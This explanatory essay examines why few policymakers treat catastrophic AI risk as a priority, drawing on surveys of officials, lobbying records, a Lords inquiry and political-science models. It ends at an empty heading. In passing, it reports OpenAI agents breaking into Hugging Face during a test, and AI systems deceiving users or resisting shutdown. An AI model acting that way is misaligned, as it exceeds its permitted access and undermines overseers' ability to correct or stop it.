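# Why few policymakers have shared a recognition of AI risk, and what has moved them

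## What would it mean for policymakers to share a recognition of AI risk?

Since 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build AI have warned policymakers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Policymakers here means elected politicians, ministers and senior officials who can shape law or government action. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and the successors their makers expect to build. Some policymakers have signed statements and drafted bills, and many have shown a passing interest, but few have kept the subject a high priority for long.

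### The dangers and the statement of 2023

The warnings cover several dangers, some much more speculative than others. The most familiar is misuse, where a person or a state uses an AI system to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that this "would be catastrophic", as quoted in García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The worry grows with superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Extinction risk, the most disputed of these dangers, is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans.

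A politician can accept one of these and reject the rest. A senator who is very worried about automated hacking may still regard extinction as science fiction, so a count of politicians "worried about AI" is of little use unless it specifies what they worry about.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached a wide political audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*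 (2023), the signers at that point also included a former president of Estonia, but no leader from Meta. Few serving policymakers signed, though the first fifty names include Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

Some readers suspected that the sentence was a sales pitch, a concern the Los Angeles Times discussed in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). That is somewhat plausible for executives who profit when their product looks powerful, but much less so for Bengio, an academic, or Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. Sincere signers could still be wrong. The sentence also commits them to very little, since it gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would happen and proposes no policy. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four,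 as the Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sign the same sentence without contradicting themselves.

### Five levels of recognition

"Recognising" a risk can mean anything from having heard of it to legislating against it. Separating five levels of recognition is useful because the evidence for each is different.

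| Level | What it means | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | The politician has heard the argument and can roughly repeat it | Answers to a survey or interview |
| Persuaded | The politician thinks the danger is real | Private answers, where there is little to gain by pleasing the questioner |
| Saying so in public | The politician states the belief under their own name | Speeches, signatures, articles |
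| Giving it priority | The politician spends time, staff or political capital on it at the expense of something else | Diaries, staff assignments, questions to ministers |
| Acting | The politician uses the powers of office | Bills, votes, inquiries, budgets, treaties |

Joan Pettifer, an invented member of the UK Parliament, reads two articles about AI risk after a colleague mentions it. Some weeks later, a campaign group gives her a briefing, and she comes away thinking that humans could lose control of AI within her own career. She signs the group's statement on extinction risk, then goes back to a hospital closure and several hundred unanswered letters. She doesn't ask any minister about AI or assign any of her staff to the subject. Eight months later, an amendment on testing advanced AI comes to a vote, and she votes against it because her party tells its members to. She is now accurately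 recorded as both a signatory of the statement and an opponent of the amendment.

Politicians don't have to pass through the levels in order, either. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about an incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company, as IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A politician could take that action while holding almost any view on extinction. A legislator can also vote for safety rules out of party loyalty or dislike of technology companies. Actions also vary in size, and writing a letter is a much smaller and easier step than passing a law.

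Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont and one of the most outspoken politicians on the issue, sees the failure as one of priority. He wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI was getting "far too little discussion in Congress", a complaint that would hold even if every member had heard of the danger.

### Three senses of "shared"

Policymakers could share a recognition of AI risk in the sense that many of them recognize the risk, that members of different parties do, or that each policymaker who recognizes it knows that the others do too.

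In a 100-seat chamber split evenly between two parties, 45 members of one party and 6 of the other might believe the risk is serious. That is a bare majority, but nearly all of it comes from one party. In the US Senate, 51 is usually too few, because most legislation needs 60 votes and the president can veto what passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives both as reasons why many AI proposals may fail even under a Congress that favours them. If 30 members of each party believed the risk was serious, they would be numerous enough and the belief would cross party lines, but whether a law followed would still depend on whether those 60 knew that the others shared their belief.

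Policymakers who want a law may keep quiet about it because nobody wants to act alone. Suppose a senator gains 2 units of political credit for backing a bill that passes and loses 3 for backing one that fails, because donors and opponents remember. If she puts the chance of passage at *p*, she can expect to gain from backing it only when 2*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 60%. If sixty senators want the law but each guesses that only twenty colleagues agree, each will put *p* close to zero and keep quiet. Each then takes the others' silence as confirmation of the guess.

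Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most people in a group hold a belief and wrongly assume that the others don't. The best evidence that it matters in politics comes from climate change. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six opinion surveys of the public in the United States and China, and of political and intellectual elites in the United States. Respondents tended to assume that other people thought as they did, and most of them also underestimated how many others accepted climate science or wanted climate policy. In an experiment, support for climate policy rose after people corrected their estimates of what others believed. Expressing support for a policy is not the same as casting a politically risky vote for it, and the effect may not be the same size for AI, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to climate.

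The Center for AI Safety had something like this in mind in 2023, since it wrote that its statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs legislators on extinction risk, uses the same phrase for people knowing that other people know. (In game theory common knowledge is stricter: everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Campaigners seldom need more than the first step or two.)

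Mutual knowledge helps only where the belief already exists. If a politician thinks her colleagues are unconvinced and she is right, better information about their views will discourage her. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, argue in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website, that the hard part is getting people to understand the threat. If they are right, making existing beliefs visible will achieve little until people understand the threat.

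The other limit is that mutual knowledge may not be enough to sustain a treaty. Mildenberger and Tingley distinguish coordination, where an agreement can sustain itself once everyone has adopted it, from cooperation, where each party gains by cheating and some institution has to deter it. Mutual knowledge does much to solve coordination problems. An agreement to slow the development of advanced AI looks more like cooperation, at least for a government that thinks it could race ahead safely while its rivals hold back. Two governments could each know that the other is frightened and still need a way to check what the other is building.

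### Kingdon's policy window

Even a belief that is widespread, cross-party and mutually known may produce no law. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US federal government's agenda, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets it out clearly. Kingdon described three separate streams that can run in any order, rather than a sequence in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best.

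In the problem stream, policymakers' attention shifts abruptly. They take seriously only a fraction of the very long list of problems they could attend to. A sudden event can push a problem up the list, but even a big event may fade quickly unless it fits a worry that people already had.

The policy stream is slow. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate proposals for years and soften them until they look workable, affordable and tolerable to the public and to elected politicians. By the time a problem gets attention, it is usually too late to start from scratch, so the proposals that succeed tend to have been prepared in advance, sometimes for a different problem. Kingdon also noticed that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

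The politics stream covers policymakers' motive and opportunity to act, which can come from a swing in the national mood, pressure from organised interests, or a change of government.

A policy window opens when the streams meet, so that a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide for a short time. Most windows close before anyone has used them. Policy entrepreneurs, people inside or outside government who invest heavily in a favoured solution, wait for a window and try to join their proposal to whatever problem has just caught attention.

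Kingdon's account also bears on what expert warnings can achieve. Cairney and Zahariadis distinguish uncertainty, a lack of information, from ambiguity, which arises when the same problem can be understood in several ways. Tobacco has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that harms its users, and part of a public health epidemic. A finance minister could not have decided which of these views to act on from more lung cancer data alone. Advanced AI is ambiguous in the same way. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. He wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. A briefing on the technical risk may reduce his uncertainty without changing how he sees the issue.

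DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that many of the hundreds of studies using the framework fail to define or measure its concepts consistently. This matters when applying it to particular episodes, because it is easy to look back at a law and declare that a window must have been open. The framework is useful when one can say which stream was missing, and could in principle have said so beforehand.

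### Who decides what reaches a leader

Leaders see very little of this directly. Kingdon's followers distinguish visible participants, such as presidents, ministers, opposition leaders and journalists, from hidden ones, such as civil servants, political staff, analysts and academic specialists. The visible participants mostly affect which problems get attention, while the hidden ones mostly shape the options. Cochrane, the health research network, uses this distinction in its training material on political analysis. A president may be very good at raising an issue and still be unable to produce a workable solution or get one through Congress.

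Ordinary legislators rely on a small office to filter what reaches them. García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025, reports that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency matters. Some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to study AI, so whether a warning reaches the legislator can depend on whose email is at the top of the inbox that morning. Several members and their staff told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, so anyone warning about the risks had to compete with those firms for the little time available.

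Committees are the next filter, and a powerful one in the United States. The majority party's committee chairs control the hearing calendar and can use subpoenas to compel testimony, and a bill that no committee takes up usually dies when the two-year Congress ends. A change of majority can therefore alter what Congress investigates even if no member has changed their mind. In the executive branch, ministers and personal advisers play a similar role by deciding which memo the leader reads, who gets a meeting, and whether a warning comes with a proposal. An adviser in the right office who is convinced of AI risk can therefore matter more than dozens of convinced backbenchers, though that influence may end when the adviser leaves the job.

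### From 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: Elon Musk and many people in the field signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
- November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety.
- February 2025: the UK declined to support the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit.
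- Spring 2026: Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, drew the concern of officials in the Trump administration.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.
- September 2026: warnings from Anthropic insiders alarmed Congress, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, though members agreed on little, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).
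- Later that month: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call covered in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives.
- November 2026: Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- December 2026: bills and drafts circulated in Congress, some with support from both parties, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

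## How many policymakers take the risk seriously, and how do we know?

Three surveys of American officials come closest to answering this question, but none shows what percentage of policymakers take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Two included elected politicians, but their questions covered harms such as surveillance, job losses and bias, not extinction or loss of control. The third included direct questions about loss of control and mass death, but most respondents were defence officials, diplomats, White House staff and outside experts. Politicians' public statements are easier to collect than survey answers but harder to interpret.

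### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became front-page news within weeks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local politicians from before and after the release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials for researchers, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the questionnaire, and a separate sample of 504 completed it a year later. Because the samples are separate, we can't tell whether any particular official changed their mind.

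Local officials have almost no power over advanced AI. Hatz and colleagues studied them partly because local rules can spread to higher levels of government, as when Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

The questionnaire covered 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Across both waves, 83% of officials expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% worse data security, 59% more political polarization and 53% a weaker American democracy. But 62% expected more innovation, and 51% expected better transport and infrastructure. Democrats and Republicans gave fairly similar answers to most of these questions.

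The survey's 17 effects did not include loss of control or extinction. The closest to catastrophe was a change in the chance of war between great powers. A majority (56%) expected AI to raise that chance, and about a quarter said they didn't know. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk because the survey didn't ask how much the chance would rise. An official who expects it to go from 5% to 5.1% gives the same answer as one who expects it to double.

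Between the two waves, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with Republicans moving from 43% to 68% and Democrats from 75% to 84%. Hatz and colleagues found no other statistically significant change on the 17 effects or on specific policies, and they conclude that expectations of harm stayed stable. This may understate the shift. Their estimates for jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy and democracy all moved towards pessimism, but none of these changes was significant after they corrected for running many tests, and they acknowledge that the correction makes real changes easier to miss.

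Officials' answers to a broader question, about AI's overall impact up to 2100, changed a lot between 2022 and 2023. The share expecting a positive impact fell from 37% to 22%, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 55%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers also used this question to measure the result of a separate experiment, so some respondents may have read different material before answering.

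Most of the specific policies were popular too. Of the officials asked, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so each figure comes from about a third of the sample. A majority (58%) rejected a universal basic income as a response to AI, so the officials weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read.

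Just over half said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

### State legislators in the winter of 2021–22

State legislators have more power, and several states have passed AI laws. In December 2021 researchers emailed 7,355 of them, inviting them to take a short online survey on AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) analyses the 129 replies, which came from 44 states. Staff could answer for the office, so some of the respondents counted as legislators may be aides.

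Respondents chose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too hard to address. The second was that those risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Most respondents (73%) chose the second, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Asked whether it was too soon to regulate AI or too risky to wait, 65% said regulation should start now. Nearly everyone (96%) agreed that AI should be "carefully managed", but it is hard to imagine a politician disagreeing with that.

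A legislator could sincerely call AI's risks a major concern in this survey while thinking only about facial recognition. The questionnaire's introduction gave examples of AI such as blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting what people will buy online, and it listed self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robotics as important issues. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release. The question closest to catastrophic risk was about weapons that choose their own targets, and the questionnaire included nothing on extinction or on humans losing control of AI.

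### What a 2% response rate can hide

The 129 replies are 1.8% of the invitations. Jacobson and colleagues describe this rate as typical for such a survey, but it leaves a lot of room for a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

If 73% of the 129 respondents called AI's risks a major concern, that is about 94 people. The other 7,226 legislators didn't answer. The true share would be 1.3% if they all disagreed and 99.5% if they all agreed. Neither figure is remotely plausible, but we can't rule out either from the replies alone, and any estimate in between depends on assumptions about the legislators who didn't answer.

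The obvious worry is that a legislator who is concerned about AI is more likely to open an email about it. Let *s* be the share of respondents who are concerned and *k* the number of times likelier a concerned legislator is to reply than an unconcerned one. The true share is then *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 73%, it works out as follows:

| How much likelier a concerned legislator is to reply | True share who are concerned |
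|---|---|
| Half as likely | 84% |
| Equally likely | 73% |
| Twice as likely | 57% |
| Three times as likely | 47% |
| Five times as likely | 35% |

If concerned legislators were three times as likely to reply to this survey as unconcerned ones, the response rates would be only 2.7% and 0.9%. That gap would be hard to notice from the outside, but it would be enough to make a minority look like a large majority. The bias could also run the other way, for example if legislators who dislike regulation were more eager to reply.

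The usual margin of error, about 8 percentage points either way for 129 replies, doesn't cover any of this because it assumes that the respondents are a random sample. More replies wouldn't help if they kept coming from the same kind of person.

Jacobson and colleagues compared their respondents with the full population of state legislators. The sample matched well on sex, chamber and length of service. Republicans made up 65% of the sample and 54% of all legislators, an excess the researchers call slight. The parties answered so similarly that reweighting them to their true shares leaves the headline figure at about 73%. However, reweighting can't correct for any difference in interest in AI, because that interest isn't known for all legislators.

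The survey of local officials has a milder version of the same problem. Officials were sampled randomly but chose whether to respond, and Hatz and colleagues warn that those who responded may differ systematically from those who declined. The rise between the two waves is probably more reliable than the level in either one, because a bias that was equally strong in both years would largely cancel out. The bias wouldn't cancel out if ChatGPT had also changed which officials wanted to answer questions about AI.

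### National security practitioners in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked the most direct questions about catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 US practitioners and experts, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents answered in confidence, and the think tank offered $150 to those who completed the survey.

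The think tank sent 350 invitations and had a response rate of 32%, compared with 1.8% for the state legislators. But much of the selection happened before the invitations went out, because the team recruited through professional contacts and then asked participants to suggest others. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. Sample size can't do that, since a thousand people recruited through the same contacts would lean the same way as a hundred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede in their methods chapter that the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important issue.

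The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. The funding gives no reason to doubt the respondents' sincerity, but the sponsor already had a firm position on the subject.

Most of the respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior White House staff, so many fit the definition of a policymaker. Few can have been elected, because only 17% of those with government experience (about 16 people) had worked in Congress, and that includes staff and support agencies as well as members.

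About 63% of these people expected something like artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work) by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They expected something like superintelligence about five years later.

The think tank's staff have described the answers on loss of control in three different ways. In the full report, the median respondent put the chance that AI would be outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, instead reports that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that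 it would. The full report's version is the one to rely on. Its median of 33% means that at least half of the respondents thought AI would more likely than not stay under control, though 87% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more.

The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. About 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and a quarter of all respondents put it at 10% or more. The typical respondent therefore finds loss of control quite plausible within ten years and a catastrophe rather unlikely within about 25. Perhaps many of them imagine AI systems that humans can't control but that do limited damage, or perhaps they read the two questions differently. Either way, worry about loss of control is not a good proxy for worry about mass death, even among people who work on security.

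The most publicized finding is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI. The percentage covers only respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk and the level they would accept. It includes a respondent who accepts a risk of 0.1% and estimates 0.5%, one who accepts 10% and estimates 40%, and, taken literally, anyone who wrote zero for both. The finding is good evidence that most of this group are uneasy about the current course, but it does not show that 61% of security officials expect a disaster.

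Even in a group this attentive to AI, 72% of respondents ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats to US national security, while only 39% ranked the less familiar danger of humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems that high.

In Mauro's write-up of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili notes that the survey opened right after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed right before the Hugging Face incident. She said in the press release that she was sure the later incidents would have influenced the results. If she is right, the figures are already a little out of date, and those for loss of control are probably too low.

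In the confidential answers, 93% of the 42 people who completed the section on cybersecurity favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI's cyber risks. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that strong agreement on mandatory regulation in the anonymised answers "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". This is partly because serving officials often can't campaign in public even if they want to. Still, the gap suggests that counting public statements would miss many people who are already persuaded.

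### Signatures, quotations and bills

In 2023 Ted Lieu was one of the few sitting legislators who had signed a statement on extinction risk. By 2026 campaigners had lists of dozens of names, including the British parliamentarians who signed a statement from ControlAI. Recognition appears to have grown rapidly, and some of that growth is surely real. A politician who signs takes a reputational risk that an anonymous survey respondent doesn't.

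A list of signatures doesn't show how many politicians were asked to sign. If a campaign asks 10 legislators one year and 1 agrees, then asks 400 two years later and 40 agree, the list is forty times longer, but the share who agreed is still 10%. To know whether support has grown or the campaign has just asked more people, we would need to know how many politicians it approached and how many refused. A missing name is even weaker evidence, since the politician may disagree, may agree but fear ridicule, or may have an office that never opened the email.

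Another problem with collections of quotations is that the collector chooses what to include. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists fourteen quotations as evidence that a growing number of officials recognise the threat. Some are unambiguous, such as one politician's description of artificial superintelligence as "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Others are much further from a personal belief in catastrophe. One speaker reports "some concern" among knowledgeable people in the industry about AI escaping control, and another gives equal time to experts who think human-level AI is decades away or impossible. A third refuses to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, but is objecting to a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which a firm believer in states' rights could oppose without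 any view on extinction.

These quotations suggest that American politicians of both parties can now talk about loss of control in public without embarrassment. That is a real change, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

One could instead count bills, which take some work to produce and can be roughly compared with a total. Hatz and colleagues cite a rise in AI-related bills in Congress from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and 191 bills in state legislatures in 2023, of which 14 became law. These counts include bills on any aspect of AI. Jacobson and colleagues list the 19 AI measures that state legislatures passed between 2019 and 2022, which concern matters such as job interviews, insurance pricing, facial recognition and school computer science. None deals with loss of control or extinction. Using the number of AI bills to measure concern about catastrophe would therefore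 greatly exaggerate that concern, at least for those years.

### Where the evidence leaves gaps

On the five levels of recognition, from awareness to action, the sources sit in different places, and they also concern different dangers:

| Source | Levels it bears on | Closest it comes to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues, local officials | Aware, persuaded | The chance of a great power war |
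| Jacobson and colleagues, state legislators | Aware, persuaded, plus activity the respondents report themselves | Autonomous weapons |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security practitioners | Persuaded, in confidence | Loss of control, and at least 10 million deaths |
| Signatures and quotations | Saying so in public | Varies with the wording, up to extinction |
| Counts of bills | Acting | Usually nothing |

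The elected politicians in these surveys answered questions about the less extreme dangers, and a mostly unelected group of practitioners answered the questions about the extreme ones. We can't infer from the results that politicians share the practitioners' fears, because the practitioners spend their careers on threats and most of them had already worked on AI.

Priority is the level with the least evidence. The state legislators' questionnaire included a question on how high a priority AI should be for state governments compared with issues like healthcare and education. This is useful, but it is much easier to tell a researcher that an issue deserves priority than to put other work aside for it.

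None of the three studies followed the same people over time, so they can't show whether a briefing, an incident or a new model changed anyone's mind. Neither survey of elected officials included a question about what respondents thought their colleagues believed, so we can't judge from them whether recognition is mutual. Mildenberger and Tingley asked that question about climate change, and a similar question about AI would add about a minute to a survey of legislators.

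## Why do most politicians not treat advanced AI as a serious danger?

Politicians may be unconcerned about advanced AI because they have had no real chance to learn about the danger. Their offices have little time to study it, and many of the people who talk to them about AI are selling it. Or they may have heard the argument and found it unconvincing. One good briefing could persuade a politician who has never heard the case, but those who have weighed it and disagree, perhaps rightly, will want better evidence.

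Both explanations can be true, either of different politicians or of the same politician on different points. Nobody has counted how many politicians each one fits. The evidence is mostly a campaigner's account of her meetings, the published diaries of ministers, one parliamentary inquiry, some written arguments and a survey of AI experts.

### What UK parliamentarians knew

The most detailed account of politicians' knowledge comes from García Martínez's meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians for ControlAI. She estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used it just for occasional help from ChatGPT with tasks such as writing a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the wider debate.

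MPs' offices are so small and busy that it would be surprising if they knew much more. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have even less help, usually two to four staff. Most of the staff she met said they wanted to learn about AI but didn't have the time.

Some of the doubts she heard came from poor experience with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and she found this view relatively common. Someone who knows AI only through a clumsy customer service chatbot has little reason to think later systems could be dangerous.

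Other politicians misunderstood how AI works. In the follow-up *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that parliamentarians at introductory briefings were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they can't yet reliably prevent such behaviour. Politicians who think it was programmed in will naturally assume that an engineer can remove it.

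One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were building a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!" This is a judgement about how companies behave, and a short lesson on neural networks wouldn't change it. García Martínez usually replies by asking whether boards always prevent harm. A better objection may be that a board can stop only its own company, and may be reluctant to if it expects a competitor to carry on.

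Another group, the politicians she calls defeatist, reasoned that if governments haven't managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, they have little hope of managing something as powerful as advanced AI. These politicians doubt that parliament can do anything about the danger, so a proposal that looked workable would probably do more to persuade them than another warning. In a later briefing, one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

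The American evidence is thinner. In the follow-up, García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver and who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House didn't know that people can't look inside a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and read how it works. These are anecdotes from someone arguing for more spending on advocacy, but they fit with Hatz and colleagues' finding that just over half of local US officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

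García Martínez's account is good evidence that many politicians know little about AI, but poor evidence of how many have considered the danger and rejected it. The 80 to 85% figure is her impression, and she didn't test anyone. A politician who thinks extinction risk is nonsense can decline the meeting, which looks the same as being too busy. If he does attend, he will probably keep that opinion to himself, as she warns other campaigners that parliamentarians are typically polite and won't say they think an argument is stupid.

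Politicians can also take a danger seriously without knowing much about it. Few MPs could explain how a virus mutates or how a reactor melts down, but they take pandemics and nuclear accidents seriously because officials, scientists and colleagues they trust tell them to. Ignorance explains low concern about AI only if the people politicians rely on aren't warning them about it.

### Who gets to talk to ministers?

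In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that the AI industry held more than 530 meetings on AI with UK ministers between October 2024 and December 2025. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, they found 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside.

They worked from the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish every quarter, and from a register of lobbyists for hire. Each row in the lists gives a minister, a date, an organisation and a line on the purpose, so someone has to decide which rows are about AI and which organisations count as industry. This is harder than it sounds:

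- For 6 January 2025, DSIT (2025) has separate rows for Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft, each with the same purpose, a "sequence" of talks on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. One round of talks can therefore add several meetings to the total.
- In April 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, met the drug company Merck about medicines pricing, clinical trials and AI, according to DSIT (2025). One could reasonably count this as an AI meeting or leave it out.
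- In October 2025 his successor, Liz Kendall, met Universal Music Group about AI and copyright, as DSIT (2026) records. Universal is certainly a business, but record labels and AI developers tend to want opposite things on copyright.

The post's figures for the department aren't entirely consistent either. It gives 314 meetings in one place and 350 in another. If 314 of the 350 were with industry and 36 were not, the ratio would be 8.7, as reported, but the post also puts all the non-industry voices at 28. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "roughly nine to one".

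lgonza and the co-author have an interest in the result, which they disclose. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of ControlAI's staff among its founders, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. The count appears in a post recommending more funding for ControlAI, whose recruitment of parliamentarians looks more impressive if a large lobby was pushing the other way.

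A separate count in Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found 161 meetings between the technology industry and the government during Labour's first six months in office, from July to December 2024. Ministers held 90 of them with just five companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Baroness Jones, responding for the government, denied that it listens only to big technology firms.

lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the comparison with ControlAI, which had about one ministerial meeting in the same period, is uneven. Companies concentrated on ministers, while ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to publish. The figures therefore don't show that ministers turned ControlAI away, or that an ordinary MP hears from nine companies for every critic. The lists seem to include phone calls and online events, according to mySociety's *Opening up government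 ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023), but they are incomplete because political advisers don't have to publish their meetings with companies. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* recounts that the Guardian needed 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm the meetings of Chandra, an adviser to Keir Starmer.

Industry's share of about 90% at the technology department is also fairly normal, and the imbalance isn't specific to AI. At the UK's business department, businesses made up 92.4% of those whom ministers and senior officials met between early 2023 and mid-2024, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025). Arguably, both departments should still hear from more people outside business.

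Not all of these companies came to say that AI is safe. Kyle met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. However, the meeting purposes listed in Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) are mostly about growth and public services. One of Kyle's two meetings with OpenAI covered AI, digital infrastructure and the digital transformation of the public sector.

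Kyle's case is evidence against the view that lobbying keeps ministers ignorant of the danger. In Munich in February 2025, in the middle of these meetings, he warned about losing control of AI, so he had plainly heard the argument. The meetings seem more likely to have affected how he spent his time. A minister who keeps meeting companies about growth and digital infrastructure may believe in the danger and still rarely get round to addressing it.

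### A committee that looked into it

The members of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had a much better chance to learn about AI than most politicians, because they took evidence for an inquiry. In their February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, they considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes them as calling it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten.

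Although the committee members thought less extreme catastrophes were unlikely, they couldn't rule them out, partly because there might be no early warning, and they recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. A campaigner and a committee member could therefore support the same testing law while disagreeing completely about extinction.

Other politicians felt differently about the same findings. In the Lords debate on the inquiry, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer called the committee's work thorough and said he was "deeply worried" about the pace of development. We can't infer from one committee in early 2024 how most politicians would respond to the evidence, particularly now that AI is far more capable. But the inquiry shows that politicians can study the subject seriously and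 conclude that extinction is a distraction.

### The case for low concern

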